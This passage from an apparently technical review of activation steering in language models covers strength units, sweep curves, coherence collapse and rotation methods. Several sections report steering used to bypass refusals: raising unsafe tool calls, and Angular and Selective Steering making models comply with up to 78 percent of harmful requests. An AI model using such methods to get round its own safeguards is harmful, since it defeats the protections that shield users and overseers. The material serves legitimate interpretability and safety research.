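The raw coefficient α multiplies the steering vector at whatever length the recipe gave it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two best-known recipes set this length differently. Activation Addition leaves the difference between its two prompts at its original length. Contrastive Activation Addition equalizes the lengths of its vectors across behaviours but not across layers, so the same coefficient produces different changes under the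 two methods. Scaling every vector to length one removes this difference but still doesn't account for the activation's norm.

Another option is to measure strength against the distance between two groups of examples. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, does this to change the language in which a model answers. For each pair of languages, Srivastav selects a direction s that separates their activations, measures the average distance D between the two languages along it, and adds

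δ = αDs.

Setting α = 1 moves the source language's average activation to the target language's average along this direction. In Qwen 3.5-2B, that was enough to switch fully from Spanish to Chinese at layer 20, while a full switch from English to Spanish at layer 17 used α = 3. These values are easy to interpret because anything above 1 goes past the target language's natural average. However, α does not measure the size of the change relative to the whole activation.

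### Units based on the activation norm

Srivastav therefore also reports the relative strength,

ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖,

where h′ is the activation after the intervention. When comparing two kinds of steering vector with very different lengths, Srivastav matched them by ρ instead of α. For a vector at right angles to the activation, ρ is the a in the dilution table, so a reader can look up how much of the original content reaches the next sublayer.

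ρ belongs to a single token, so keeping it fixed means recomputing α at every position.

Two interventions with the same ρ can change the sublayer's input by different amounts. At ρ = 0.5, a vector at right angles to the activation turns it by 27 degrees, while one that points the same way does not turn it. ρ also counts every entry equally, although entries with small learned gains barely reach the sublayer. In a model with LayerNorm, adding the same number to every entry gives a nonzero ρ but does not change what the sublayers receive.

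La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, use one length for all prompts, set as a fraction of the root-mean-square norm. For each of a set of validation prompts, they calculate the root-mean-square norm N over all token positions except padding. They then add

δ = (η/κ)v, where κ is the average of ‖v‖/N over those prompts.

With η = 0.10, the change averages 10 percent of N on the validation prompts. This makes settings easier to compare across models, but N includes every token in the prompt, so a first token with a very large activation norm could make a strong intervention look weak.

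Even the same η can have different effects in different models. La Cava and Tagarelli steered eight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters with a vector built from stories about a person's past good conduct. The models then had to choose one of three actions on that person's behalf. At η = 0.10, the probability of the most moral action rose by 17.1 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. In Qwen2.5 7B, it rose by only 0.8 points, although the odds rose about twelvefold. When a probability is already close to 100 percent, a large increase in the odds changes it little. For example, raising the odds twelvefold takes a probability of 99 percent to 99.9 percent.

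### Units based on natural variation

Activations vary along a steering direction even without an intervention. This natural variation can serve as a unit, so that a strength of 2 means a shift of two typical deviations. In Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, the unit comes from projecting a set of reference activations onto a direction s. If uⱼ is the projection of activation j, then

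σ = 1.4826 · median of |uⱼ − median(u)|, and δ = aσs.

Here a is the dimensionless strength, not the length ratio used earlier. For a normal distribution, the factor 1.4826 makes σ equal to the standard deviation. Because σ is based on medians, outliers have little effect on it. For the projections 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, σ is about 1.5, while the standard deviation is about 39.

Bonás and colleagues steer models toward or away from unsafe tool calls, which are harmful requests to run an outside function. They tried six sizes of a, from 0.25 to 8, and chose among those that did not do too much damage to ordinary tool use or response quality. These are the settings for increasing unsafe calls:

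| Model | σ | Chosen a | Length of the change | Increase in unsafe calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.75 | 8 | 22.0 | 76.5 points |
| Ministral-3-8B | 2.36 | 1 | 2.4 | 6.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.54 | 4 | 14.2 | 19.7 points |

The strengths chosen for the three models differ by a factor of 8 in units of σ and by a factor of 9.3 in length, so measuring strength by natural variation hardly brought the models closer to a common setting. The comparison is rough because each tested size was double the last and the Qwen setting was the largest available.

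The value of σ depends on the reference activations. Bonás and colleagues take them from the last token of each prompt but apply the change to every prompt and response token. For the three smaller models above, the reference prompts are the harmful requests used to build the direction, while for three larger models they are harmless prompts. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B both ended up with a = 4, but one unit of a is not quite equivalent in the two models.

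Within each model, Bonás and colleagues use the same σ for every direction, including random controls. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, because the changes are equal in length. But a = 4 means four typical deviations only along the reference direction, and the same length could be many more typical deviations along a random direction.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, measure changes to the outputs of individual attention heads in ordinary standard deviations. They shift one head's output by two standard deviations in each direction and measure the response at other sites, using each site's own standard deviation as the unit. This puts sites with very different norms on one scale. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Falcon model, a shift of one unit at an early head moved a later point in the residual stream by 0.045 units under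 one task instruction and 0.035 under another. So the same measured strength can have a different downstream effect when only the instruction changes.

Converting a shift from standard deviations to ρ requires measuring the standard deviation along the chosen direction. If activations with 4,096 entries and a norm of 25 varied equally in all dimensions around zero, the standard deviation along any direction would be 25/√4096, or 0.39. A shift of four standard deviations would then give ρ = 0.06. In practice, activations vary much more along some directions than others, so four standard deviations can also be a large share of the norm.

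### One intervention in six units

The Llama-3.1-8B setting, with a = 4 and a length of 14.2, can serve as an example. The other numbers are invented. Suppose the same direction comes from a difference of means with length 5, and the prompt is the one from the earlier example, with a first token of norm 2,000 followed by 99 tokens of norm 25.

| Unit | Vector added | Value | What the value leaves out |
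|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | αv | α = 2.8 | Length of v; activation norm |
| Unit vector | αs | α = 14.2 | Activation norm |
| Distance between groups | αDs | α = 2.8 | Activation norm; variation within each group |
| Relative strength | ρ‖h‖s | ρ = 0.57, or 0.007 at the first token | Angle to the activation; growth in later layers |
| Fraction of root-mean-square norm | ηNs | η = 0.07 | Differences between tokens |
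| Natural variation | aσs | a = 4 | Activation norm; variation along other directions |

The first and third values match because the distance between the two groups along the difference-of-means vector is the length of that vector, 5. Both ρ and η express the change as a share of the activation norm, but one is 57 percent and the other is 7 percent. This gap is due entirely to the first token.

If the vector is at right angles to the activations, it turns ordinary tokens by about 30 degrees, and their original content reaches the next sublayer at 0.87 of its usual size. A token with half the usual norm would have ρ = 1.13 and keep only 0.66 of its original content. Almost nothing changes at the first token.

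If the researcher moves the same vector to a layer where all norms are twice as large, ρ and η fall by half, while the raw coefficient and the unit-vector coefficient stay the same. The other two values depend on the distance between the groups and the natural variation at the new layer.

### Does length mean anything?

Yao and colleagues question whether the length of an activation or steering vector has any meaning of its own. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts through linear structure such as directions in activation space. No common version of the hypothesis includes a way to measure lengths or angles, so a researcher who treats length as meaningful is adding an assumption.

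To make this precise, they ask which changes to the activations count as mere changes of description, much like switching from metres to feet. In mathematics, such a set of changes is a group, and the way it transforms the activations is a group action. They compare three groups:

| Allowed changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Which vectors lie on a common line or plane |
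| Rotation or reflection, uniform rescaling and a shift | Angles between directions as well |
| Rotation or reflection and a shift | Lengths and distances as well |

The length of an intervention stays the same only under the third group, which allows the fewest changes.

The relative strength ρ can change under the first group. Let h = (3, 4) and v = (3, 0), and add v with α = 1, so that ρ = 3/5 = 0.6. Now stretch the first coordinate by a factor of four, which gives h = (12, 4) and v = (12, 0). This is the same intervention in different coordinates, and α is still 1, but ρ is now 0.95. When v is a difference of means, α stays the same under all three groups because v changes along with the activations. By this criterion, the raw coefficient α is the most robust unit, although it is the crudest and still depends on the examples used to compute v.

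ρ is unaffected by rotation and uniform rescaling. A shift does affect it, because adding the same vector to every activation changes their norms but not the length of the intervention. Natural variation passes both tests: a shift leaves σ unchanged, while uniform rescaling changes σ and the activations by the same factor. Yao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about an earlier steering method that uses the standard deviation along its direction.

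Their argument also applies to vectors from linear probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from an activation. A probe's weights have as many entries as a steering vector, but they scale inversely with the activations. If all activations become ten times as long, a difference of means does too, but the probe's weights must shrink to a tenth of their length to give the same prediction. If a researcher adds the raw weights at a fixed α, ρ then falls by a factor of 100.

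The strongest reply is that RMSNorm divides by the Euclidean norm, so stretching one coordinate of the residual stream would generally change what the model computes, but scaling all coordinates by the same factor has no effect, as the factor-of-ten thought experiment showed. In the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, there is therefore good reason to compare a vector's length with the activation's norm, but not to treat the length alone as meaningful.

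This reply does not work everywhere in the network. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys through their dot products. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves the dot products unchanged. So do many transformations that stretch queries more in some directions than others, if the keys change to compensate. Many models also rotate pairs of entries in these vectors according to token position, which rules out some of these changes. But Yao and colleagues show that enough remain to alter the norms of keys and the angles between them without affecting the model's output, so for keys, even ρ partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Yao and colleagues propose measuring the difference between two keys by the average squared change in attention scores when one replaces the other. Like KL divergence, this measures a change by its effect, but on attention scores rather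 than on the model's output.

Yao and colleagues accept that the norms in one trained model are facts about that model. Someone who only wants to steer that model can use those norms without further justification. Showing that ρ = 0.5 is a good strength in general requires evidence from other models and training runs.

### What to report

No single number is enough to reproduce an intervention, but five items cover most of what a reader needs: the layer, the token positions, the norm of the vector, the norm of the activations and ρ. For the worked example, the line would be:

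*Output of layer 26, counting from 0; all prompt and response tokens; ‖v‖ = 5.0 with α = 2.8; median activation norm 25 before steering, first token excluded; median ρ = 0.57.*

The description of the layer should include whether the change is made before or after the block, since norms can differ between the two. Positions matter because ρ is the same whether the change is made to one token or a thousand. Srivastav, for instance, distinguishes between steering only the last prompt token, only the response, and both. A reader can use the two norms to convert the setting into most of the other units. Anyone who uses natural variation should also report σ and describe the reference activations. If ρ varies widely between tokens, a range such as the 10th to 90th percentile is more informative than the median alone.

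## Sweeping the strength and reading the curve

A sweep applies one intervention at a series of strengths and measures the output at each. If the researcher keeps the direction, layer, token positions, prompts and sampling settings the same, any change along the resulting strength curve comes from strength or from chance. The curve usually starts flat and then climbs steeply, and at high strength the text stops making sense.

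### The flat start

Small changes to an activation often have almost no effect on the output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the last token's activation after the first layer for two different prompts and moved from one activation to the other in small steps. When the prompts called for different continuations, as with "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output barely changed at first, jumped partway along and then barely changed again. They call the flat stretches stable regions. Between prompts with nearly the same meaning, the output changed at an almost steady rate. The jumps became sharper in larger models and later in training, and randomly initialized models had none. Several other model families behaved the same way, but Gemma did not.

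Later layers seem to actively reduce small changes. In an experiment in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the steered and unsteered activations became more alike from layer to layer, and the injected vector's projection decayed exponentially. The projection is an absolute length, so it shrinks only if later layers add something that opposes the injected vector. The growing similarity alone would not show this, because later layers also lengthen the residual stream, which dilutes the injected vector. Later layers cannot cancel an arbitrarily long vector, because normalization limits the size of what they add.

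Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) describe the same behaviour geometrically in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They passed circles of equal-norm activations through several layers of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Around an activation from real text, the layers drew neighbouring points together, so the activation sat in an attracting basin. A barrier where the layers pushed points apart usually lay between two such activations. On this account, steering does little until it carries the activation across a barrier. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals lay in one basin and those from compliant answers in another. Moving a single token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

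The measurement can also make a curve start flat. KL divergence is zero without steering and cannot go below zero, so in any smooth model it at first rises with the square of the strength. A tenth of the strength gives a hundredth of the divergence. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that KL divergence typically stayed on a plateau and then rose roughly in a straight line. Part of that plateau would appear even without error correction. Sampled text also hides small effects, because a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand is ten times as likely but will still almost never appear in a few dozen answers.

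Whatever the cause, a researcher who ends the sweep on the plateau will mistake a working vector for a useless one.

### Turning an activation until the output responds

How soon the output responds depends on the direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* tests whether models are more sensitive along directions that represent a concept. The test turns an activation h toward a direction d while keeping its norm constant:

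h(θ) = cos θ · h + sin θ · ‖h‖ · d

Here d has length one and is at right angles to h. The main experiments make this change at an early layer, measure how far the activation moves at the second-to-last layer, and take the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this distance exceeds a threshold.

Sensitivity varies so much between directions, by up to 70-fold when measured by KL divergence, that a single threshold for all of them did not work. The study therefore compares each pair of directions with mixtures of the two. Let x and y be the parts of a mixture along the two directions when the plateau breaks, and let x₀ and y₀ be the sizes that each direction needs alone. The measurements fit the curve

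(x/x₀)ᵖ + (y/y₀)ᵖ = 1.

With p = 2, a mixture breaks the plateau at the same rescaled size as a pure direction. With a higher p, the mixture has to be larger. If both directions have the same threshold, an even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either one alone, which gives the last column here:

| Type of direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra size for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
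| Difference of means for a concept | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4% |
| MELBO, optimized for a large downstream effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3% |
| Difference of means for randomly paired prompts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | under 1% |
| Principal component (a direction of large natural variation) | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | under 1% |

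The randomly paired prompts are the strictest control, because they are used in the same way as the prompts for the concept directions but the pairs share no concept. The result for concept directions held in six models from different families. It also weakened steadily, from about 2.4 to 2.0, as the researchers turned the concept directions toward random ones. So the preference is consistent, but a 6 percent difference is small for anyone setting a strength.

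The value of p may be larger for directions that match the model's own features exactly. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with the true ones. In one version of that network, the plateau ended at a size of 4.1 to 4.3 along two true features, 4.7 along an equal mixture of the two, and 5.9 along random directions. If language models behave similarly, a noisy steering vector needs more strength to leave the plateau, which also enlarges its off-target part.

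The paper does not establish whether error correction causes the plateaus. They could instead reflect a general robustness that models learn in training, although that alone would not explain why concept directions differ from the controls.

The paper's examples of steered text come from turning the activation by 20 or 30 degrees. For a vector at right angles to the activation, these angles correspond to a relative strength ρ of 0.36 or 0.58, so a sweep that stops at ρ = 0.1 may never leave the plateau.

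### A theory of the steep middle

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the shape of the curve for a simplified language model. Its vocabulary is divided into non-overlapping concepts of equal size. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after any other. The model converts a vector for each context directly into logits, with no attention or normalization, and has learned the true probabilities perfectly. The steering vector is a difference of means. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of words.

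Under these assumptions, each token z has a score M(z): its average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. Adding the vector at strength α changes the token's probability from P(z) to

P(z) · e^(αM(z)) / (sum of the same product over all tokens).

A token's probability therefore rises as long as its score is above the average score of the tokens the model is currently likely to produce. That average increases with α, because steering shifts probability toward high-scoring tokens, and it eventually exceeds the score of every token except those with the highest score. As the paper proves, the probability of most tokens therefore rises to a peak and then falls. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest score, whose probability only rises, and those with the lowest, whose probability only falls. Tokens outside the target concept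 peak at lower strengths than tokens in it, because their scores are zero or less while the target tokens' scores are positive.

With invented numbers for four tokens, whose scores are 0 for "the", −1 for "sad", 1 for "glad" and 2 for "joyful", the formula gives:

| α | the | sad | glad | joyful | glad or joyful | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |
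| 1 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 5.41 |

The probability of "glad" peaks a little above α = 2, then falls as "joyful" becomes more likely. The probability of the whole concept never falls. The paper's second result is that this probability follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. The curve starts flat even though this simplified model has no later layers that could damp anything, so a flat start in concept probability is not in itself evidence of damping.

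The third result concerns cross-entropy. Near zero strength it rises by about

½ · α² · (variance of the scores),

where the variance is an average over contexts. The scores in the example have a variance of 0.23, so the rule predicts a rise of 0.11 at α = 1, close to the exact 0.13. At α = 5 it predicts 2.9, far below the exact 5.4, because the rule holds only near zero. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, so a small step in either direction costs almost nothing and a larger one always costs something. This concerns average performance on the training text. Steering can still improve a particular task.

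Doubling a small strength thus quadruples the damage, while the gain in the concept is at first roughly proportional to strength. The first part of a sweep therefore does little damage relative to the gain.

### Checks on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 transformers with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families plus a one-layer model of their own. They steered toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics.

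The rise and fall of token probabilities appeared across models and concepts, even with vectors built from only ten examples on each side. The tokens that became most probable at high strength were harder to predict. At the final layer they tended to be the tokens with extreme scores, consistent with the theory, but generally not at intermediate layers. Cross-entropy had the expected U shape around zero in every model, until normalization flattened the curve at large strengths.

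The sigmoid prediction was less accurate, and the researchers describe it as "more often true than false". To test it, they sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at each strength and asked another model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept was present. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and early layers had the most exceptions. Where punctuation became the most probable token, the text degenerated before the concept dominated it.

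One exception came from a judging error. When Gemma 3 1B was steered toward evil, the concept curve rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. Giving the judge a new prompt, with examples of sad or gloomy text that should not count, removed most of the first rise. A dip in a strength curve is therefore a reason to read the outputs on both sides of it before looking for a cause inside the model.

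The peak for each token also moves from one context to another, which is a further reason why no single α suits every prompt.

### The collapse of coherence

The simplified model does not represent answer quality, so a study has to measure it by judging whole responses. Bas and Novak (2025) did this in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 toward 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 score each response from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. Trait scores followed an inverted U, peaking at low to moderate coefficients, while coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at large coefficients.

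The curves differed by type of behaviour:

| Type | Examples | Trait score in the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | Among the highest peaks, at modest coefficients |
| Style and format | Capital letters, double spacing | Among the highest peaks; some gain from more strength |
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | Lower peak, earlier decline |
| Misalignment | Deception, sycophancy | Lower peak, earlier decline |
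| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | Worst overall, with early loss of quality |

This ranking is uncertain. In the same paper's comparison with prompting, personality traits have the highest average score under steering, 90.8, while persona archetypes score only 67.1. The type that looks easiest to steer evidently depends on how the scores are combined.

The formatting-like traits that gained from more strength are a limited exception to the general decline. Double spacing responded well to steering, but capital letters often scored lower under steering than when a prompt simply asked for them. A judge can also recognize double spacing in a response that no longer answers the question, so some of the apparent tolerance for strength may appear only in the trait score while the text deteriorates as usual.

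Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples used to compute the vector. For the vegan persona, vectors from small datasets did best at low coefficients, while those from larger datasets kept improving at higher coefficients and broke the text later in the sweep. A less noisy direction would have this effect. But they also report that the difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the dataset grew. A shorter vector needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect, so part of the shift may be just a change of scale.

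The loss of quality can be abrupt. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) study steering that switches on and off at random from token to token. They first calibrated the strength α by steering every token in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to reduce toxicity or make the text fearful or sad. As α increased, the effect levelled off. Perplexity stayed stable at first and then rose sharply, as did the share of repeated three- and four-word sequences. They set α just below the start of this rise, at 2 to 2.5 for Llama and 30 to 35 for Gemma.

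Those settings depend on three safeguards active during the sweep: restoring each activation's original norm, capping its component along the steering direction, and penalizing repeated tokens. In a test on Gemma, switching the safeguards off raised perplexity from about 30 to 82 and roughly tripled repetition. Without them, the curve would probably turn at a lower strength. The repetition penalty also suppresses one of the symptoms the sweep is meant to detect.

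One reason for the abruptness is that a model reads its own output. A nonsensical token becomes part of the context for the next one, so a single failure can spoil the rest of the answer. Suppose each token has a small, independent chance of derailing the text. For an answer of 128 tokens, the chance of reaching the end intact is:

| Chance of derailing per token | Chance of an intact answer |
|---|---|
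| 0.1% | 88% |
| 1% | 28% |
| 3% | 2% |

A per-token change that is barely visible in a short test thus ruins most long answers. A strength that is safe for one-sentence replies may be too high for essays, so the sweep should use answers as long as those the model will eventually write.

### More of the concept, less of the trait

In the theory, the target concept only becomes more likely as strength increases, yet judges report that the trait fades at high strength. Both can be true because the concept's probability and the judges' rating of the trait are different quantities.

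Taimeskhanov and colleagues instructed their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even if the sentence made no sense. Bas and Novak used a separate rubric for each trait to rate how much the response exhibited it. In the four-token example, α = 5 produces "joyful" 94 percent of the time. Text made up almost entirely of that word would always pass the first test, but few readers would call it a joyful answer.

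Real models can also stop expressing the concept. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) prints a response at α = 2.5 that consists mostly of the words "it", "just" and "right". Its coherence score is 90 points below the baseline, and its trait score is 10 points below. The theory does not cover such cases because it leaves out the later layers and the normalization, which can favour tokens unrelated to the concept.

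The downward half of an inverted U is weak evidence that the direction is wrong, because the trait score will fall even with a good direction once the text becomes incoherent.

### Choosing an operating point

The illustrative sweep below uses invented numbers for 100 prompts at each strength. A permissive judge records whether any concept word appears, and a stricter judge scores trait and coherence from 0 to 100.

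| ρ | Concept word present | Trait | Coherence | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8 | 92 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 9 | 92 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 18 | 91 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 48% | 42 | 88 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 74% | 63 | 82 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 73 | 74 | 7% |
| 0.6 | 95% | 77 | 60 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 55 | 28 | 46% |
| 1.2 | 100% | 15 | 5 | 90% |

If the researcher requires a mean coherence of at least 75, the best setting is ρ = 0.4, with a trait score of 63. At 0.5, coherence is 74, just below the limit. The trait score is highest at 0.6, but coherence there is only 60. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 4 points to the trait score and lowers coherence by 14, so the peak of the trait curve is a poor target even without a formal limit.

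The limit is between 0.4 and 0.5, so one more run is worthwhile. The interpolated estimates at 0.45 are a trait score of about 68 and a coherence score of about 78. If coherence scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean over 100 prompts has a standard error of 2, so the one-point miss at 0.5 could easily be chance. Testing on new prompts would show whether it was, and would also correct for the luck of picking the best of several noisy results.

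Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly recommend first finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead fixes a target coherence, uses binary search to find the strength that produces it, and reports the trait score at that strength.

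In the table, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.4 recovers the 45 points of trait lost to scale error. No single strength shared across prompts can recover the remaining 37 points with this direction, unless the researcher relaxes the coherence limit. Direction error may account for much of that gap, but some of it could arise because different prompts need different strengths.

### How a sweep misleads

The simplest mistake is to use too coarse a grid. With only ρ = 0.2 and 0.8, the illustrative vector appears either to do very little or to wreck the text, so a researcher might reject a usable direction. A coarse grid can also hide a peak in real curves. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured how often steering produced answers that were both harmful and coherent. The share rose over the lower strengths they tested and fell at higher ones, where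 the output degenerated, so a sweep with one setting at each end could miss most of the effect. A practical approach is to double the strength at each step until the text breaks, then test strengths between the last good setting and the first bad one.

A metric can also give broken text a good score. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion, by steering with vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. Without steering, Qwen 3 32B chose the agreeable answer 84 percent of the time. Each question appeared with its two answers in both orders, so a model damaged enough to always pick the first option would score 50 percent. That would look like a 34-point improvement, larger than the 21 points achieved by the vector built specifically to reduce sycophancy.

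Kelkar and colleagues therefore flagged any setting where the rate fell to about half and the preference between the answers was close to that under random vectors. They flagged the Pacifist vector at +500, for example, which made Qwen repeat "the truth that is the truth" over and over. Reading a few free-text answers at every strength would catch this kind of failure quickly.

Keyword scoring can also undercount correct answers. On 16 factual questions, their scorer gave the purpose-built vector credit for only 9 answers, partly because it classed a plain agreement that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. An AI reviewer that read the responses found the correct fact in all 16.

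A subtler problem is that averages can hide differences between prompts. At ρ = 0.4 in the illustrative sweep, the mean trait score of 63 could mean that every prompt scored about 63, or that 63 percent of prompts scored 95 while the rest stayed at the unsteered 8. In the second case, more strength might help the prompts still at 8 but push the others toward collapse. Likewise, a mean coherence of 82 could mean that 89 percent of answers score 92 and the other 11 percent are gibberish that scores 0, yet the setting would still pass a limit of 75.

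Averaging also changes the shape of the curve. If the response to each prompt jumps sharply but at a different strength, the mean rises gradually, even though no single prompt's response does. Janiak and colleagues, comparing models, point out that an average curve can also become sharper just because the individual jumps move closer together. Lee and Heimersheim, who averaged over about two million tokens, found that the differences between types of direction were less clear-cut in individual curves.

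Averaging over vectors can hide just as much. In the study by Kelkar and colleagues, Pacifist was one of three roles in an agreeable family. At high coefficients on Qwen, it behaved very differently from the other two, and a family average hides that difference.

A researcher can guard against most of this by keeping each prompt's scores and plotting some individual curves next to the mean. It is safer to base the coherence limit on the share of answers above a cut-off than on the mean. For example, requiring at least 95 percent of answers to score above 50 would reject the setting at which one answer in nine is gibberish.

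## Setting angle and norm separately

A sweep over α changes an activation's angle and norm together. Several recent methods instead rotate the activation toward the steering direction, so researchers can set the angle separately and check whether the norm matters.

### Rotating instead of adding

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate an activation along the shortest arc toward s. With u for the activation's direction and ω for its angle to s, the new activation is

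h′ = ‖h‖ · [sin((1 − t)ω) · u + sin(tω) · s] / sin ω

The setting t is the fraction of the angle between h and s that the rotation covers. At t = 0 nothing changes, and at t = 1 the activation points along s. With h = (5, 12) and s = (1, 0) again, ω is 67 degrees. Setting t = 0.5 halves the angle and gives (10.8, 7.2), which still has norm 13. Addition reaches the same angle at α = 13 with (18, 12), whose norm is 21.6. The second entry represents everything in the activation other than the steering direction. Rotation shrinks it from 12 to 7.2, while addition leaves it at 12 and makes the whole vector longer.

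The next RMSNorm removes that difference in norm, so the following sublayer receives the same input either way. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) therefore treats addition and directional ablation as special cases of rotation in the plane that contains h and s. Addition can turn an activation by any angle below 180 degrees, and ablation always leaves it at 90 degrees to s.

Their own method uses one fixed plane for every activation. The first axis, b₁, is a refusal direction, chosen because it agrees best with the directions found at other layers. The second axis, b₂, captures the main way in which those directions vary with depth. If p is the part of h that lies in the plane, then

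h′ = h − p + ‖p‖ · (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Every token gets the same target angle θ. Vu and Nguyen moved θ around the full circle in 10-degree steps, in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing, although the effect was weak in Gemma 2 9B. Rotating activations in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models.

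The angle θ is measured inside the plane and is not the activation's angle to s. The concept score after the rotation is (‖p‖/‖h‖) · cos θ. If an activation has norm 25 and its in-plane part has norm 5, the score is only 0.2 even at θ = 0.

Dang and Ngo use the same kind of plane but turn p by a fixed offset φ instead of moving it to a fixed angle:

h′ = h − p + R(φ)p, where R(φ) is a rotation by φ within the plane.

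They argue that Angular Steering does not preserve the norm. They show that at θ = 0 the output usually differs from the input, and conclude that the two norms must differ as well. This does not follow, because different vectors can have the same length. For example, an in-plane part of (3, 4) becomes (5, 0), and both have length 5. The two methods differ instead in how they treat differences between tokens. A target angle makes all the in-plane parts point the same way, while a fixed offset preserves the angles between them.

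Dang and Ngo also steer only at layers where the average positive and negative examples project onto the steering direction with opposite signs. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, their method, Selective Steering, made the model comply with 74 percent of harmful requests, compared with 13 percent for Angular Steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 78 and 74 percent. Since both methods keep the norm, the large gain in Qwen2.5-1.5B must come from the choice of layers, the fixed offset or both. The study provides little evidence about how rotation compares with addition, because its results for plain addition and Angular Steering are identical to four decimal places in all eight models.

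### The case for a fixed norm

The first argument for preserving the norm is that, because of normalization, steering does not need to change an activation's length. You et al. add that length does not seem to encode the behaviour, since the average norms for true and false answers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct differ by less than 1 percent at every layer. Adding a steering vector can also produce lengths that later layers rarely receive.

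The first two observations show only that changing the norm is unnecessary, not that it is harmful. Most comparisons between rotation and addition don't isolate the effect of the norm, because they also change something else.

You et al. report large gains on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average of three multiple-choice scores rose from 38 to 53, while the best additive method reached 42. Written answers, scored as truthfulness times informativeness, rose from 48 to 55. But their method includes a gate that turns an activation further the more it points away from s and leaves well-aligned activations unchanged. When they removed the gate in Qwen2.5 7B, multiple-choice accuracy was still higher than with the additive methods, but written answers became much worse at high strength.

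Rotation has its own version of too much strength. You and colleagues swept the gate's maximum rotation in Llama 3.1 8B, with these results for written answers:

| Rotation setting | Truthful | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 96% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 92% | 54% |
| 0.7 | 86% | 43% | 37% |
| 1.0 | 97% | 12% | 11% |

At the highest setting, the model almost never states a falsehood, mainly because it almost never gives an informative answer. The norm is exactly the same in every row, so this effect comes from the angle alone.

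A fairer test in the same paper compares ungated rotation with addition at equal loss of effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions a set of activations spans. When effective rank fell by about 50, rotation scored 8 to 10 points higher on multiple choice. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra* (2026) found that a spherical update protected models from harmful prompts better than a matched additive one. But the additive update also moved the activations in a different pattern, so neither result isolates the effect of the norm.

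### Six operations on one direction

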